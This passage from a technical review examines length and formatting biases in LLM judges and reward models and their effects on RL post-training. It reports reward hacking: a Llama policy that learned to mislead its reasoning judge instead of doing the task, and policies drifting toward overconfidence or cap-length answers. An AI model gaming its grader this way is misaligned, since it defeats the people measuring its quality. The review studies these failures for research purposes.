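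The prompt also changed the result. GPT-4o was near neutral with a simple prompt but clearly preferred longer responses when it had to reason step by step first. Claude's bias score also rose when it had to reason first, both with and without a rubric. The same prompts raised Claude's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench, a set of paired responses, from 58.0% to 65.2% with reasoning and 69.5% with reasoning and a rubric. People may share some of the preference for longer answers, or the prompts may have improved Claude's judgement in other ways. A bias score describes a judge with a particular prompt, so researchers who change the prompt need to measure the bias again.

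With the simple prompt, formatting had a larger effect than length for every judge except Llama, whose preference for markdown (+0.40) was about as strong as its preference for longer answers. When the content was the same, the judges' preference for markdown (headings, lists and bold text) over plain prose ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two human annotators chose markdown only 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs. Longer responses often contain more headings and lists, so a judge may seem to favour length when it favours formatting. The tests ran between April and June 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

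### Reward models that prefer concise solutions

Reward models can be biased in the opposite direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on GSM8K problems. For each problem, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a wrong solution (184 words on average), a concise right one (171 words) and a verbose version of the right one (477 words). The researchers counted how often each reward model scored the right solution above the wrong one. If length didn't matter, this accuracy would be the same for concise and verbose solutions.

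| Reward model | Right solution is concise | Right solution is verbose | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2 | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

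The 2023 OpenAssistant model was no better than chance when the right and wrong solutions had similar lengths. It preferred verbose correct solutions 83.7% of the time, so this was probably because of their length and not their correctness. It might well have preferred verbose wrong solutions about as often, but the experiment didn't include any.

The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues suggest that the curation overcorrected. The AllenAI model identified most correct solutions when they were concise, but did only slightly better than chance when they were verbose.

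Llama may have introduced mistakes when it expanded the solutions, so the verbose versions would deserve lower scores. A further experiment makes this less likely to be the main explanation. The researchers found the direction in each reward model's internal activations that separates verbose correct solutions from concise ones, and removed the component along that direction before the model calculated the reward. The AllenAI model's accuracy on verbose solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy on concise ones barely changed. The OpenAssistant model's advantage on verbose solutions disappeared. If the newer models had mainly been detecting occasional mistakes, removing one direction linked to verbosity should have helped much less.

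A grader can therefore push a policy towards shorter answers as well as longer ones. A policy trained with the OpenAssistant model could raise its reward by expanding its solutions, and one trained with the AllenAI model could do so by trimming verbose ones, in both cases without improving the mathematics.

The push may be weak in practice, because GRPO compares only rollouts for the same prompt, which usually differ less in length than these constructed solutions. Fein and colleagues also sampled 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The correlation between length and reward within each problem averaged +0.297 for the OpenAssistant model but only between −0.024 and +0.030 for the newer ones. The newer models' penalty for verbosity would thus matter most for a policy that writes some very long solutions.

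The direction of the length preference also depends on the task. On open-ended instructions, three of the four newer models gave slightly higher rewards to longer responses, with correlations of 0.065 to 0.134. The AllenAI model gave slightly higher rewards to shorter ones, with a correlation of −0.061. Testing a reward model only on mathematics could therefore be misleading about how length affects its scores for essays or advice.

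### Length-controlled win rates

Some researchers keep a biased judge and correct its scores afterwards. The best-known example comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the score is the model's win rate. In 2024 the judge and the baseline were both versions of GPT-4 Turbo, and the score depended heavily on length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) reports that the baseline model's win rate against its own standard responses was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

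They estimated what the win rate would be if both models' responses had the same length. Their regression predicts the probability that model m beats baseline b on instruction x:

P(m wins) = σ(θₘ − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δℓ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ)

As before, σ is the sigmoid. The θ terms measure the general strength of each model. Δℓ is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge. Tanh levels off, so an extra hundred words matter less when the gap is already large. The last term allows for differences in how well the models handle hard instructions. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions over all instructions.

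Suppose two models are equally strong, but one writes responses that are one standard deviation longer, and φ is 0.6. The length term is then 0.6 × 0.76, or about 0.46, which gives the model with longer responses a win rate of 61%. With the length term at zero, its win rate is 50%.

The correction narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. This increase, measured across 38 models, had a p-value of 0.07, so the evidence that the correction brings rankings closer to human votes is suggestive but not conclusive.

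This correction can undervalue longer responses that contain useful information. If a model's longer responses win because they include a step that the baseline left out, the regression can attribute part of that advantage to length, since it uses only the number of characters or words and not their content. Setting the length term to zero then removes that part of the advantage. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that the amount removed could be substantial, since GPT-4 preferred added detail but not repetition.

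Hu and colleagues propose comparing each response with a reference answer of similar length instead. This replaces a hypothetical comparison with a real one. But it doesn't test whether the length suits the question, because a 500-word response to a question that needs 50 words would be compared with another 500-word response.

Length control doesn't fully prevent manipulation either. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the controlled win rate of an 8-billion-parameter model varied from 23% to 29% when the researchers asked it for different lengths. Dubois and colleagues exploited the correction by cutting most of a GPT-4 model's outputs to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and of similar length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the first version of the correction raised it to 25.9% because the regression attributed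 the losses to length. Limiting the size of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

A correction estimated across many prompts can also fail to remove the correlation between reward and length that affects training. Fein and colleagues tested one such correction for reward models on AlpacaEval prompts. It reduced the average strength of that correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts together, but among responses to the same prompt, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so it would still have rewarded some responses for their length.

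Later leaderboards apply the same idea to human votes. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran Chatbot Arena, added response length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages to the regression that turns votes into model scores. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which gives rankings from September 2025, controls for length, markdown and loading time. These methods separate length from formatting, but they still remove credit for useful information that makes a response longer.

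Borisov and colleagues avoid this problem by using only prompts for which a short answer is clearly enough. They wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each of 304 prompts and counted how many more characters a model's response used. If the sufficient answer is "Canberra", a 200-character response has 192 excess characters. This measure wouldn't work for a mathematics problem where the model needs to write out its reasoning to find the answer.

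### Judges that check a final answer

A judge that is given the correct answer has less reason to reward length, but its mistakes can still depend on length. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted outputs into four groups by length and measured the accuracy of four recent judges: Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. On a dataset where judges decide whether an output is correct, accuracy generally fell as outputs got longer. It also fell on two other datasets, but on a fourth, some judges were more accurate with longer outputs.

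Errors like these can change judged accuracy during training even if the model's true accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model gives the right answer half the time, and the judge accepts every right answer but also 10% of long wrong answers and 2% of short wrong ones. Judged accuracy would be 55% with long responses and 51% with short ones. If the judge instead rejected more long right answers than short ones, shortening the responses would raise judged accuracy.

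Researchers can check a judge against human labels, but good agreement doesn't show whether training improved the model. In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems, with responses capped at 512 tokens. Of three runs, one accepted the right number anywhere in the response, one checked the last number, and one checked the number inside answer tags.

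To measure accuracy independently of these rules, the researcher had Claude Haiku 4.5 identify the final answer in each response, then compared it with the known answer. The judge agreed with the researcher's own labels on 48 of 50 responses, and the labels were wrong on the other two. This is good evidence that the judge could find final answers in short responses. But even a judge that makes no mistakes in 50 cases could have an error rate of about 6%, and the check didn't compare short responses with long ones.

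| Reward | Judged accuracy at temperature zero | Last-number accuracy when sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.460 | 0.265 |
| Right number anywhere | 0.460 | 0.343 |
| Last number | 0.320 | 0.325 |
| Number in answer tags | 0.480 | 0.282 |

Sampled accuracy rose in all three runs, but judged accuracy stayed the same in one, fell in another and rose by a single problem in the third. The two columns differ in both the grader and how the model picks tokens. How the model picks tokens probably matters more, because the untrained model scored about 0.44 at temperature zero with the last-number rule, close to the judge's 0.46. Chaudhry's run with a format reward similarly had higher accuracy when sampling and lower accuracy at temperature zero. Training may make right answers more likely on average without improving the single response the model produces at temperature zero.

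The reward scores overstated the improvement in accuracy. In the run that rewarded a right number in answer tags, the score rose from 0.100 to 0.270, while the share of responses with tags rose from 41.7% to 89.0%. Among responses with tags, the share with the right answer rose only from about 24% to 30%, so most of the increase in the score came from more frequent use of the tags.

The experiment used one seed per reward and 50 test problems, too few to rank the three rewards. The gap between 0.460 and 0.480 is one problem. The fall to 0.320 is a difference of seven problems, which could still be due to chance. Another seed might not reproduce it.

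## What small models learn when a judge supplies the reward

A judge's preference for long or short answers matters more in training than in testing, because training acts on it in thousands of updates. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of the benefit of a learned reward a preference for length could reproduce by itself. They used PPO to train Llama-7B models on three kinds of task, including WebGPT, a set of open-ended questions that need long answers. One reward came from a reward model. The other ignored content and depended only on the response's length ℓ and a target length L:

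r = 1 − |ℓ/L − 1|

The target for WebGPT was 156 tokens, so any response of 156 tokens earned 1 and any response of 78 tokens earned 0.5.

Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models then compared each trained model's responses with those of the starting model. On WebGPT, the model trained with the reward model won 58% of comparisons and the model trained on length alone won 56%. The win rates were 63% and 64% on dialogue, and 58% and 59% on technical questions.

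But the annotators weren't simply choosing the longer response. On WebGPT, responses averaged 100 tokens from the starting model, 230 from the model trained with the reward model, and only 118 from the model trained on length alone. The longest of eight responses sampled from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons, so training on length must have changed something else about the responses. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model added description instead. Training on length without that penalty produced responses that averaged 167 tokens and won 53%.

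The WebGPT reward model had learned little besides length. Only 2% of the gain in reward came from higher scores among responses of similar length. The reward model agreed with human preferences 61.5% of the time. Balancing its training data by length reduced agreement to 52.6%, barely better than chance.

### Five judges with the same rubrics

Newer judges use detailed rubrics, which should make them less likely to favor long responses. *Judging the Judges*, the study from the first section, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on medical questions under five different judges. All five used the same rubrics and gave each response one overall rating. Training lasted 100 steps, with 64 rollouts per step. The study then tested the models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with its own rubrics, and used GPT-4o mini to grade the responses.

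| Training judge | Mean characters | At least 4,000 characters | Score, 1,024-token cap | Score, 8,192-token cap | Regraded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 1,610 | 4.2% | 0.266 | 0.257 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 16.3% | 0.310 | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3,869 | 42.9% | 0.296 | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76.4% | 0.317 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
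| gpt-oss-120b | 4,742 | 97.0% | 0.208 | 0.322 | – |
| Qwen3-235B | – | – | – | 0.309 | 0.290 |

The response lengths and the scores with the lower cap come from 1,000 prompts, and the other scores come from 3,931. Responses became about two to three times as long under the four judges for which lengths are available. The model with the Gemini judge wrote short responses during training, but on HealthBench it wrote almost twice as much as the untrained model.

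With the 1,024-token cap, the model trained with gpt-oss-120b as the judge scored lower than the untrained one, but 97% of its responses had at least 4,000 characters, roughly where the cap cut them off. With the higher cap it scored 0.322, well above the untrained model. The two sets of prompts differ, but the untrained model scored about the same on both, so the cap probably explains most of the change. Training also used the 1,024-token cap, so this model seems to have learned to write up to the cap rather than finish within it. The lengths in the table also come from capped responses, so they understate how much some of these models would write.

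GPT-4o mini graded all of the models, including one it had trained, which could have inflated that model's score. When GLM-5.3-Flash regraded the responses, that model's score fell by 3.1 points on a 100-point scale and the DeepSeek-trained model's fell by 0.7, breaking their tie. The regraded scores don't include the untrained model, so they support the ranking of the trained models more than the size of their improvement.

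The model improved much less on questions with known answers. The researchers also trained it on science questions with the same judges and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, averaging over ten orders of the answer options. The untrained model scored 37.0%, and the trained versions scored 36.1% to 38.4%. The medical versions had gained 4 to 8 points on HealthBench. The two results come from different training sets, but they are consistent with the model having learned to write fuller answers more than it learned new facts.

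Fuller answers may also have lowered some scores. On the 146 prompts that HealthBench labels "simple", four of the five trained models scored below the untrained one. On the 132 prompts about medical emergencies, all five did, by 1 to 6 points. Someone in an emergency needs a quick instruction, so length is a plausible cause, but with so few prompts the smaller differences could be due to chance.

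### Keeping the answers short

The researchers tried two ways of limiting length with GPT-4o mini as the judge. A length penalty cut the mean response from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the model's original weights unchanged, cut the mean to 1,629 characters, with a score of 0.295. The paper's text gives different lengths for the LoRA comparison, 2,930 characters without it and 1,058 with it, but LoRA made responses about 60% shorter by either pair of figures.

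The rise to 0.314 is weak evidence that the penalty improved the answers. Scores from 1,000 prompts have a margin of error of about 0.02. The evaluation also capped responses at 1,024 tokens, which hurt the unpenalized model far more, since 42.9% of responses reached 4,000 characters without the penalty and only 0.2% did with it. The unpenalized model scored 0.339 when allowed 8,192 tokens, but the penalized model has no matching score. The safer conclusion is that half the text added little to GPT-4o mini's scores under a tight cap.

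Both methods mostly kept responses from growing, and neither made them shorter than the untrained model's 1,610 characters. With LoRA, the score rose by about 3 points with almost no change in length, so judged quality can evidently improve at least a little without longer answers.

The rubrics also didn't make the judges agree. In a later run with GPT-4o mini and a newer DeepSeek model, one rubric required the response to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, but the response argued the opposite. GPT-4o mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Across four such runs, the researchers set aside about a quarter of the rollouts because the judges disagreed strongly. GPT-4o mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those rollouts.

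Setting aside rollouts on which the judges strongly disagree seems to help. When the researchers combined ratings from GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, weighted by each judge's confidence, the trained model scored 0.330, lower than the models trained with either judge alone. When they also gave rollouts with strong disagreement an advantage of zero, the model scored 0.364, the best result in the study. It also ranked first under GLM-5.3-Flash, with 0.355.

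### A bonus for shorter good answers

In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) got answers that were shorter and higher-scoring than the starting model's. They trained Qwen3-4B, which generates reasoning before its answer, on 13,000 open-ended prompts with three sources of reward: a reward model, a judge with rubrics, and a judge that gave one overall score. With each source, they trained one version on quality alone and another with quality-gated length advantage shaping (QGLAS), which adds a bonus for shorter answers among the better ones.

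| Source of reward | Length term | IFBench | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Average score | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 29.2 | 15.6 | 16.5 | 20.5 | 3,792 |
| Reward model | None | 26.9 | 21.0 | 48.2 | 32.0 | 4,207 |
| Reward model | QGLAS | 26.0 | 20.4 | 50.5 | 32.3 | 2,845 |
| Judge with rubrics | None | 33.1 | 19.1 | 28.9 | 27.0 | 4,125 |
| Judge with rubrics | QGLAS | 33.4 | 18.9 | 28.6 | 27.0 | 2,960 |
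| Judge, overall score | None | 32.9 | 17.1 | 23.5 | 24.5 | 4,248 |
| Judge, overall score | QGLAS | 32.7 | 16.9 | 23.9 | 24.5 | 3,016 |

Training on quality alone made responses longer with every source of reward. Adding the QGLAS bonus made them 20% to 25% shorter than the untrained model's, while the average score stayed almost the same as without the bonus. The improvement in score therefore came from the quality reward.

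The average combines GPT-4.1's scores for hard prompts and creative writing with IFBench, which a program scores by checking whether a response obeys every explicit constraint in the prompt. Training with the reward model raised the average by almost 12 points but lowered IFBench. Most of that drop came from training on quality, since IFBench fell 2.3 points without QGLAS and another 0.9 with it. When either judge supplied the reward, IFBench rose by about 4 points, but creative writing improved much less. The choice of reward affected what the model learned far more than the length bonus did.

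The token counts include the model's thinking, so they don't show that the answers themselves became shorter. Weng and colleagues also applied the benchmark's length correction to the judged scores from the reward-model runs. On creative writing, it raised the untrained model's score from 16.5 to 18.9 and lowered the QGLAS model's from 50.5 to 48.3. A correction for a preference for long answers would have this effect if the QGLAS model's answers were longer. But the QGLAS model used fewer tokens in total on this test, 1,723 compared with 2,004, so it probably spent fewer tokens on thinking and more on the answer.

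The same correction reduced the gain from quality-only training from 5.4 points to 1.6 on hard prompts, but only from 31.7 to 27.3 on creative writing. Much of the apparent gain on hard prompts was therefore associated with longer answers, though some of it could still be real.

### How a length term can reverse a judge's verdict

A judge often gives similar scores to several answers to one prompt, so even a small length term can change which answers training reinforces. Suppose four answers get scores between 0.74 and 0.84, and the developers subtract 0.01 for every 100 tokens. The advantages below are differences from the group mean, not divided by the standard deviation, as in Weng and colleagues' experiments.

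| Answer | Tokens | Judge's score | Advantage from quality | With the length penalty | With QGLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 0.84 | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| B | 1,000 | 0.80 | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.015 |
| C | 400 | 0.78 | −0.01 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| D | 600 | 0.74 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The penalty reverses the signs of the advantages for B and C. Training now discourages B, which the judge scored above average, and reinforces C more than any other answer. If a program had instead scored A and B as right and C and D as wrong, the same penalty would give advantages of 0.46, 0.48, −0.46 and −0.48. No sign would change, because the penalty is too small to offset the gap of 1 between right and wrong.

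A length term can also change the sign of an answer's advantage without applying to that answer. If C alone received a bonus of 0.08, the group's mean would rise by 0.02, and B's advantage would fall from 0.01 to −0.01.

Weng and colleagues measured how often this happens by applying GR3, which divides the reward by a factor that grows with length, to stored rollouts. GR3 reversed 5.1% of advantages with the reward model, 18.6% with the rubric judge and 11.5% with the judge that gave an overall score. When they converted the same quality scores to zeros and ones, it reversed fewer than 0.7% in each case.

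QGLAS avoids reversals by calculating the advantages from quality first. An answer can then receive a bonus only if its advantage is positive and it is shorter than the average length of all answers with a positive advantage. In the example, A and B average 1,100 tokens, so only B qualifies. The bonus is larger when an answer is much shorter than the average, and smaller when the good answers differ clearly in quality. QGLAS does not penalize long answers.

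The reversals seem to lower quality. With GR3, the model averaged 2,824 tokens, about the same as with QGLAS, but it scored 29.2 on average, keeping 75% of the gain from quality-only training. When the researchers set every reversed advantage to zero during GR3 training, the model kept 87% of the gain at a similar length. Three ordinary GR3 runs with different seeds kept about 72% to 80%, so the improvement is probably not due to chance.

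QGLAS still did better than the corrected GR3, partly because it adjusts the bonus to each group of answers. With a constant bonus, the average score was 30.0 at 2,937 tokens, even though no sign changed. The weakest bonus gave the highest score, 33.4 at 3,629 tokens, and the strongest gave 29.0 at 2,274.

The 0.02 difference between B and C in the example may be noise in the judge's scores, in which case QGLAS would preserve a meaningless preference. Weng and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They want to shorten responses while staying close to what training on quality alone would do, and correcting a bad judge is a separate problem.

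### A judge that grades concision

A judge can also reward brevity directly. In *ConciseRL* (Dumitru, Peteleaza and colleagues, 2025), a judge graded each reasoning trace's concision from 1 to 10, regardless of whether the trace was correct, and a program checked the answer. In the main version, a right answer earned the trace's grade divided by 10, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

The researchers want the judge to distinguish concise reasoning from reasoning that is merely short. Two explanations of 24 tokens have the same token count, but they can deserve different grades if one gets to the point and the other uses vague phrases.

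They trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with five different judges. Length is the average share of the untrained model's tokens over five tests.

| Judge of concision | Length | Average accuracy | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 100% | 45.3% | 71.4% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.4% | 46.7% | 73.6% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.1% | 48.5% | 77.4% | 19.1% |
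| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 49.3% | 78.0% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 44.1% | 49.7% | 80.6% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 95.4% | 47.3% | 75.6% | 17.5% |

The judges all received the same instructions, but the trained models' responses ranged from an eighth of their original length to almost all of it. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, responses to school mathematics problems nearly doubled in length. Dumitru and colleagues suggest that its grades were too noisy to learn from. Asking for concision therefore doesn't guarantee shorter responses, because the result depends on how well the judge can recognize concision.

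With every judge, average accuracy rose but accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, fell. The gains on MATH-500 also depend on an unusually low starting score. The model started at 71.4%, close to the 70% that Fatemi and colleagues reported for it at temperature zero and well below the 84.2% they reported with sampling. If the tests here also ran at temperature zero, much of the gain could come from the model getting stuck in loops less often. Every version in the table scored below 84.2%.

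A second 1.5-billion-parameter model, STILL-3-1.5B-preview, started with a higher average accuracy of 50.9%. Training for concision cut its responses to 26.4% of their original length in tokens, but accuracy fell to 46.7%. This supports the idea that the first model improved partly because it had more failures to remove.

The paper's headline result on the hardest MATH-500 problems, 7.5 points higher accuracy with up to 3.6 times fewer tokens, combines figures from two versions of the method. The main version reached 57.5% accuracy, compared with 50.0%, and used about half the tokens. A version with separate rewards for accuracy and concision used 3.6 times fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell to 47.8%.

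Multiplying correctness by concision can also give a right answer a negative advantage. Suppose a group has two wrong answers and two right ones, and the right ones get concision grades of 9 and 2 out of 10. The rewards are 0.9 and 0.2 for the right answers and 0 for the wrong ones. The method subtracts the mean of the other three rewards from each reward. For the verbose right answer, that mean is 0.3, so its advantage is −0.1 and training makes it less likely, even though half the group was wrong.

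The judge's advantage over a plain length penalty was larger when the reasoning was shortened more. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, accuracy averaged 49.3% at 34.4% of the original length, while Arora and Zanette's penalty gave 43.5% at almost the same length. At about 44% of the original length, the best concision judge led the penalty by only 0.4 points. A judge seems most useful when developers want very short reasoning, where penalizing token count is more likely to remove necessary steps.

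Dumitru and colleagues also show that the plain penalty roughly halved the length of the reasoning but raised its concision grade only from 4.75 to 5.5, while their method raised the grade from 4.5 to about 7.1. But GPT-4.1 mini supplied both the training reward and these grades, so the model trained with their method was graded by the same standard it had been trained to meet. People may judge concision differently. In *ConCISE* (2025), which proposes a different measure of concision, a GPT model's direct grades had a correlation of −0.108 with human ratings, which is statistically indistinguishable from none. However, that comparison used ordinary answers rather than mathematical reasoning, and a different prompt might bring the model's grades closer to people's.

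### What else a length penalty changes

A policy penalized for long answers can still increase its reward in other ways. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that correcting one bias often causes training to reinforce another feature that the reward model also scores highly. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, and ran each setting with four seeds.

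The strongest penalty cut the mean response from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, didn't change. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%. The model's stated confidence rose on average from 0.80 to 0.84 and became less informative. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 72% of the time without the penalty and 65% with it.

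Without a penalty, training left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the 15-point drop in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues explain that hedging takes words and that reward models tend to favor a confident tone, so a shorter answer without hedges incurs less penalty and tends to score higher with the reward model. This fits the rise in confidence but doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy. The penalty may also have removed text that helped the model recall the answer, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

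A developer who tested only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called this penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biased rewards and found that none had enough reported results to rule out such a shift. For twelve of the methods, the results showed that the trained model had improved but didn't include the other features that might have changed.

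They also prove that tests on a fixed collection of responses can't show what a policy will learn from a judge. They construct four starting models that share one corrected reward, so every score on the fixed collection is identical. After training, one improves cleanly, one improves but picks up another bias, one exchanges one bias for another without improving, and one gets worse. The audits in the previous section use fixed collections, so they can reveal a biased judge but not its effect on training. Researchers have to measure that in the trained policy's own responses, and they recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user).

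Sycophancy is on the list because agreeing can take fewer words than disagreeing. Among 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault in a dispute, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty could therefore favor agreement, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

### Judges that reason before they score

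A stronger judge might be harder to satisfy with superficial changes. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), treating one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, some scoring immediately and others reasoning first. They then used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

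Policies trained with judges that didn't reason earned close to the maximum score from their own judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and neither did rubrics or a KL penalty.

When training used reasoning judges, scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising. But when the researchers read 100 responses from the Llama-3.1-8B policy, they found it had learned to mislead the judge instead of carrying out the request. The same method also misled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the policy won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several much stronger models.

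A judge's agreement with the standard hardly predicted these outcomes. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics and no reasoning scored 89.7, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned scored 85.9. Yet scores from gpt-oss-120b collapsed for policies trained with the first judge and were high for policies trained with the second. A judge can be accurate on ordinary responses and still fail on the unusual ones that a policy learns to produce during training.

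The result also shows a limit of regrading with a second model. Regrading, as in the five-judge experiment, can reveal that a policy has adapted to one judge's quirks, but it can't reveal a weakness that both judges share. Liu and colleagues found the weakness in their study by reading the responses.

### When answers became shorter and scored higher

Rewarding only judged quality didn't shorten answers in the experiments that report length before and after training. Answers grew longer under all four judges with length figures in *Judging the Judges*, and with all three sources of reward in Weng and colleagues' study. When developers also rewarded brevity, responses were shorter and scored higher than the starting model's. In *ConciseRL*, the judge supplied the brevity reward, and the higher score was for accuracy, which a program checked.

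It also mattered that the starting models wrote more than they needed to. Qwen3-4B used thousands of tokens per response, many of them for thinking, and the distilled model in *ConciseRL* averaged 3,686 tokens on the easiest MATH-500 problems. Qwen3-4B-Base's answers on HealthBench started at about 1,600 characters, and a length penalty only kept them near that length.

The source of the quality reward is a better guide than response length to whether the model has improved. With QGLAS, training with the reward model and training with the rubric judge led to responses of nearly equal length, 2,845 and 2,960 tokens. Before training, the model obeyed all the constraints in 29.2% of IFBench prompts. This fell to 26.0% after training with the reward model and rose to 33.4% after training with the rubric judge.

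## Whether shorter answers to the same question are more often right

Researchers can also study length and accuracy without training a model, by comparing the lengths of a model's right and wrong answers. Fatemi and colleagues compared them for four models on three tests, and the right answers were shorter on average for every model on every test. The table gives the mean number of tokens in right and wrong answers from the three smallest models.

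| Model | MATH-500, right / wrong | AIME 2024, right / wrong | MMLU-STEM, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 3,518 / 11,519 | 7,462 / 14,269 | 1,577 / 3,431 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 3,204 / 10,436 | 6,953 / 14,576 | 818 / 1,377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 / 815 | 779 / 989 | 382 / 460 |

More recent models show the same pattern. In *U-Space* (2026), which pools responses from three models, the median wrong response was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks. The lengths of right and wrong responses still overlapped heavily, so length is a poor guide to whether any one response is right.

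### Why pooled averages mislead

These averages pool responses to many questions, and harder questions take more tokens even when the model answers them correctly. The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model's right answers were twice as long on AIME as on MATH-500. Pooling can therefore make wrong answers look longer than right ones even if length has no effect on accuracy.

Suppose a model attempts an easy question and a hard question 100 times each. Its answers to the easy question are always 1,000 tokens long, and 90% are right. Its answers to the hard question are always 5,000 tokens long, and 30% are right. Of its 120 right answers, 90 have 1,000 tokens and 30 have 5,000, for an average of 2,000. Of its 80 wrong answers, 10 have 1,000 tokens and 70 have 5,000, for an average of 4,500. Wrong answers are on average more than twice as long as right ones, even though right and wrong answers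 to the same question are equally long.

Pooling answers to different questions can even reverse the relationship between length and accuracy. If the right answers to both questions were 500 tokens longer than the wrong ones, the pooled averages would be 2,000 tokens for right answers and 4,000 for wrong ones. Someone who saw only those averages would wrongly conclude that shorter answers are more often right.

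Responses that loop until the cap widen the gap further. Suppose about half of the distilled model's wrong answers on MATH-500 repeated themselves up to a cap of 20,000 tokens, and the rest were as long as its right answers. The wrong answers would then average the 11,519 tokens in the table. That share of looping answers is plausible, given how much repetition Zhang and colleagues found in a similar model's wrong answers.

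### Several answers to one question

Comparing responses to the same question removes the effect of mixing easy and hard questions. *ShorterBetter* (2025) samples ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems for each of the two distilled models. On problems with both right and wrong responses, the wrong ones averaged 5,541 tokens longer for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 longer for the 7-billion-parameter model. So differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the whole gap in length, but loops still could.

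In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) left out responses that were still thinking at 32,768 tokens, which removed most of the loops. They sampled 20 responses per question and compared the one with the shortest thinking, the one with the longest, and one picked at random. The table shows the results for their two small models. The mathematics figures are averages over three competitions with 30 problems each.

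| Model | Response chosen | Thinking tokens, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics | Accuracy, GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | Shortest | 6,192 | 57.8% | 46.5% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | Random | 12,869 | 41.7% | 35.5% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | Longest | 22,308 | 22.2% | 29.8% |
| Llama-Nemotron Nano, 8B | Shortest | 6,894 | 55.6% | 55.1% |
| Llama-Nemotron Nano, 8B | Random | 11,647 | 47.5% | 52.2% |
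| Llama-Nemotron Nano, 8B | Longest | 17,486 | 32.2% | 41.4% |

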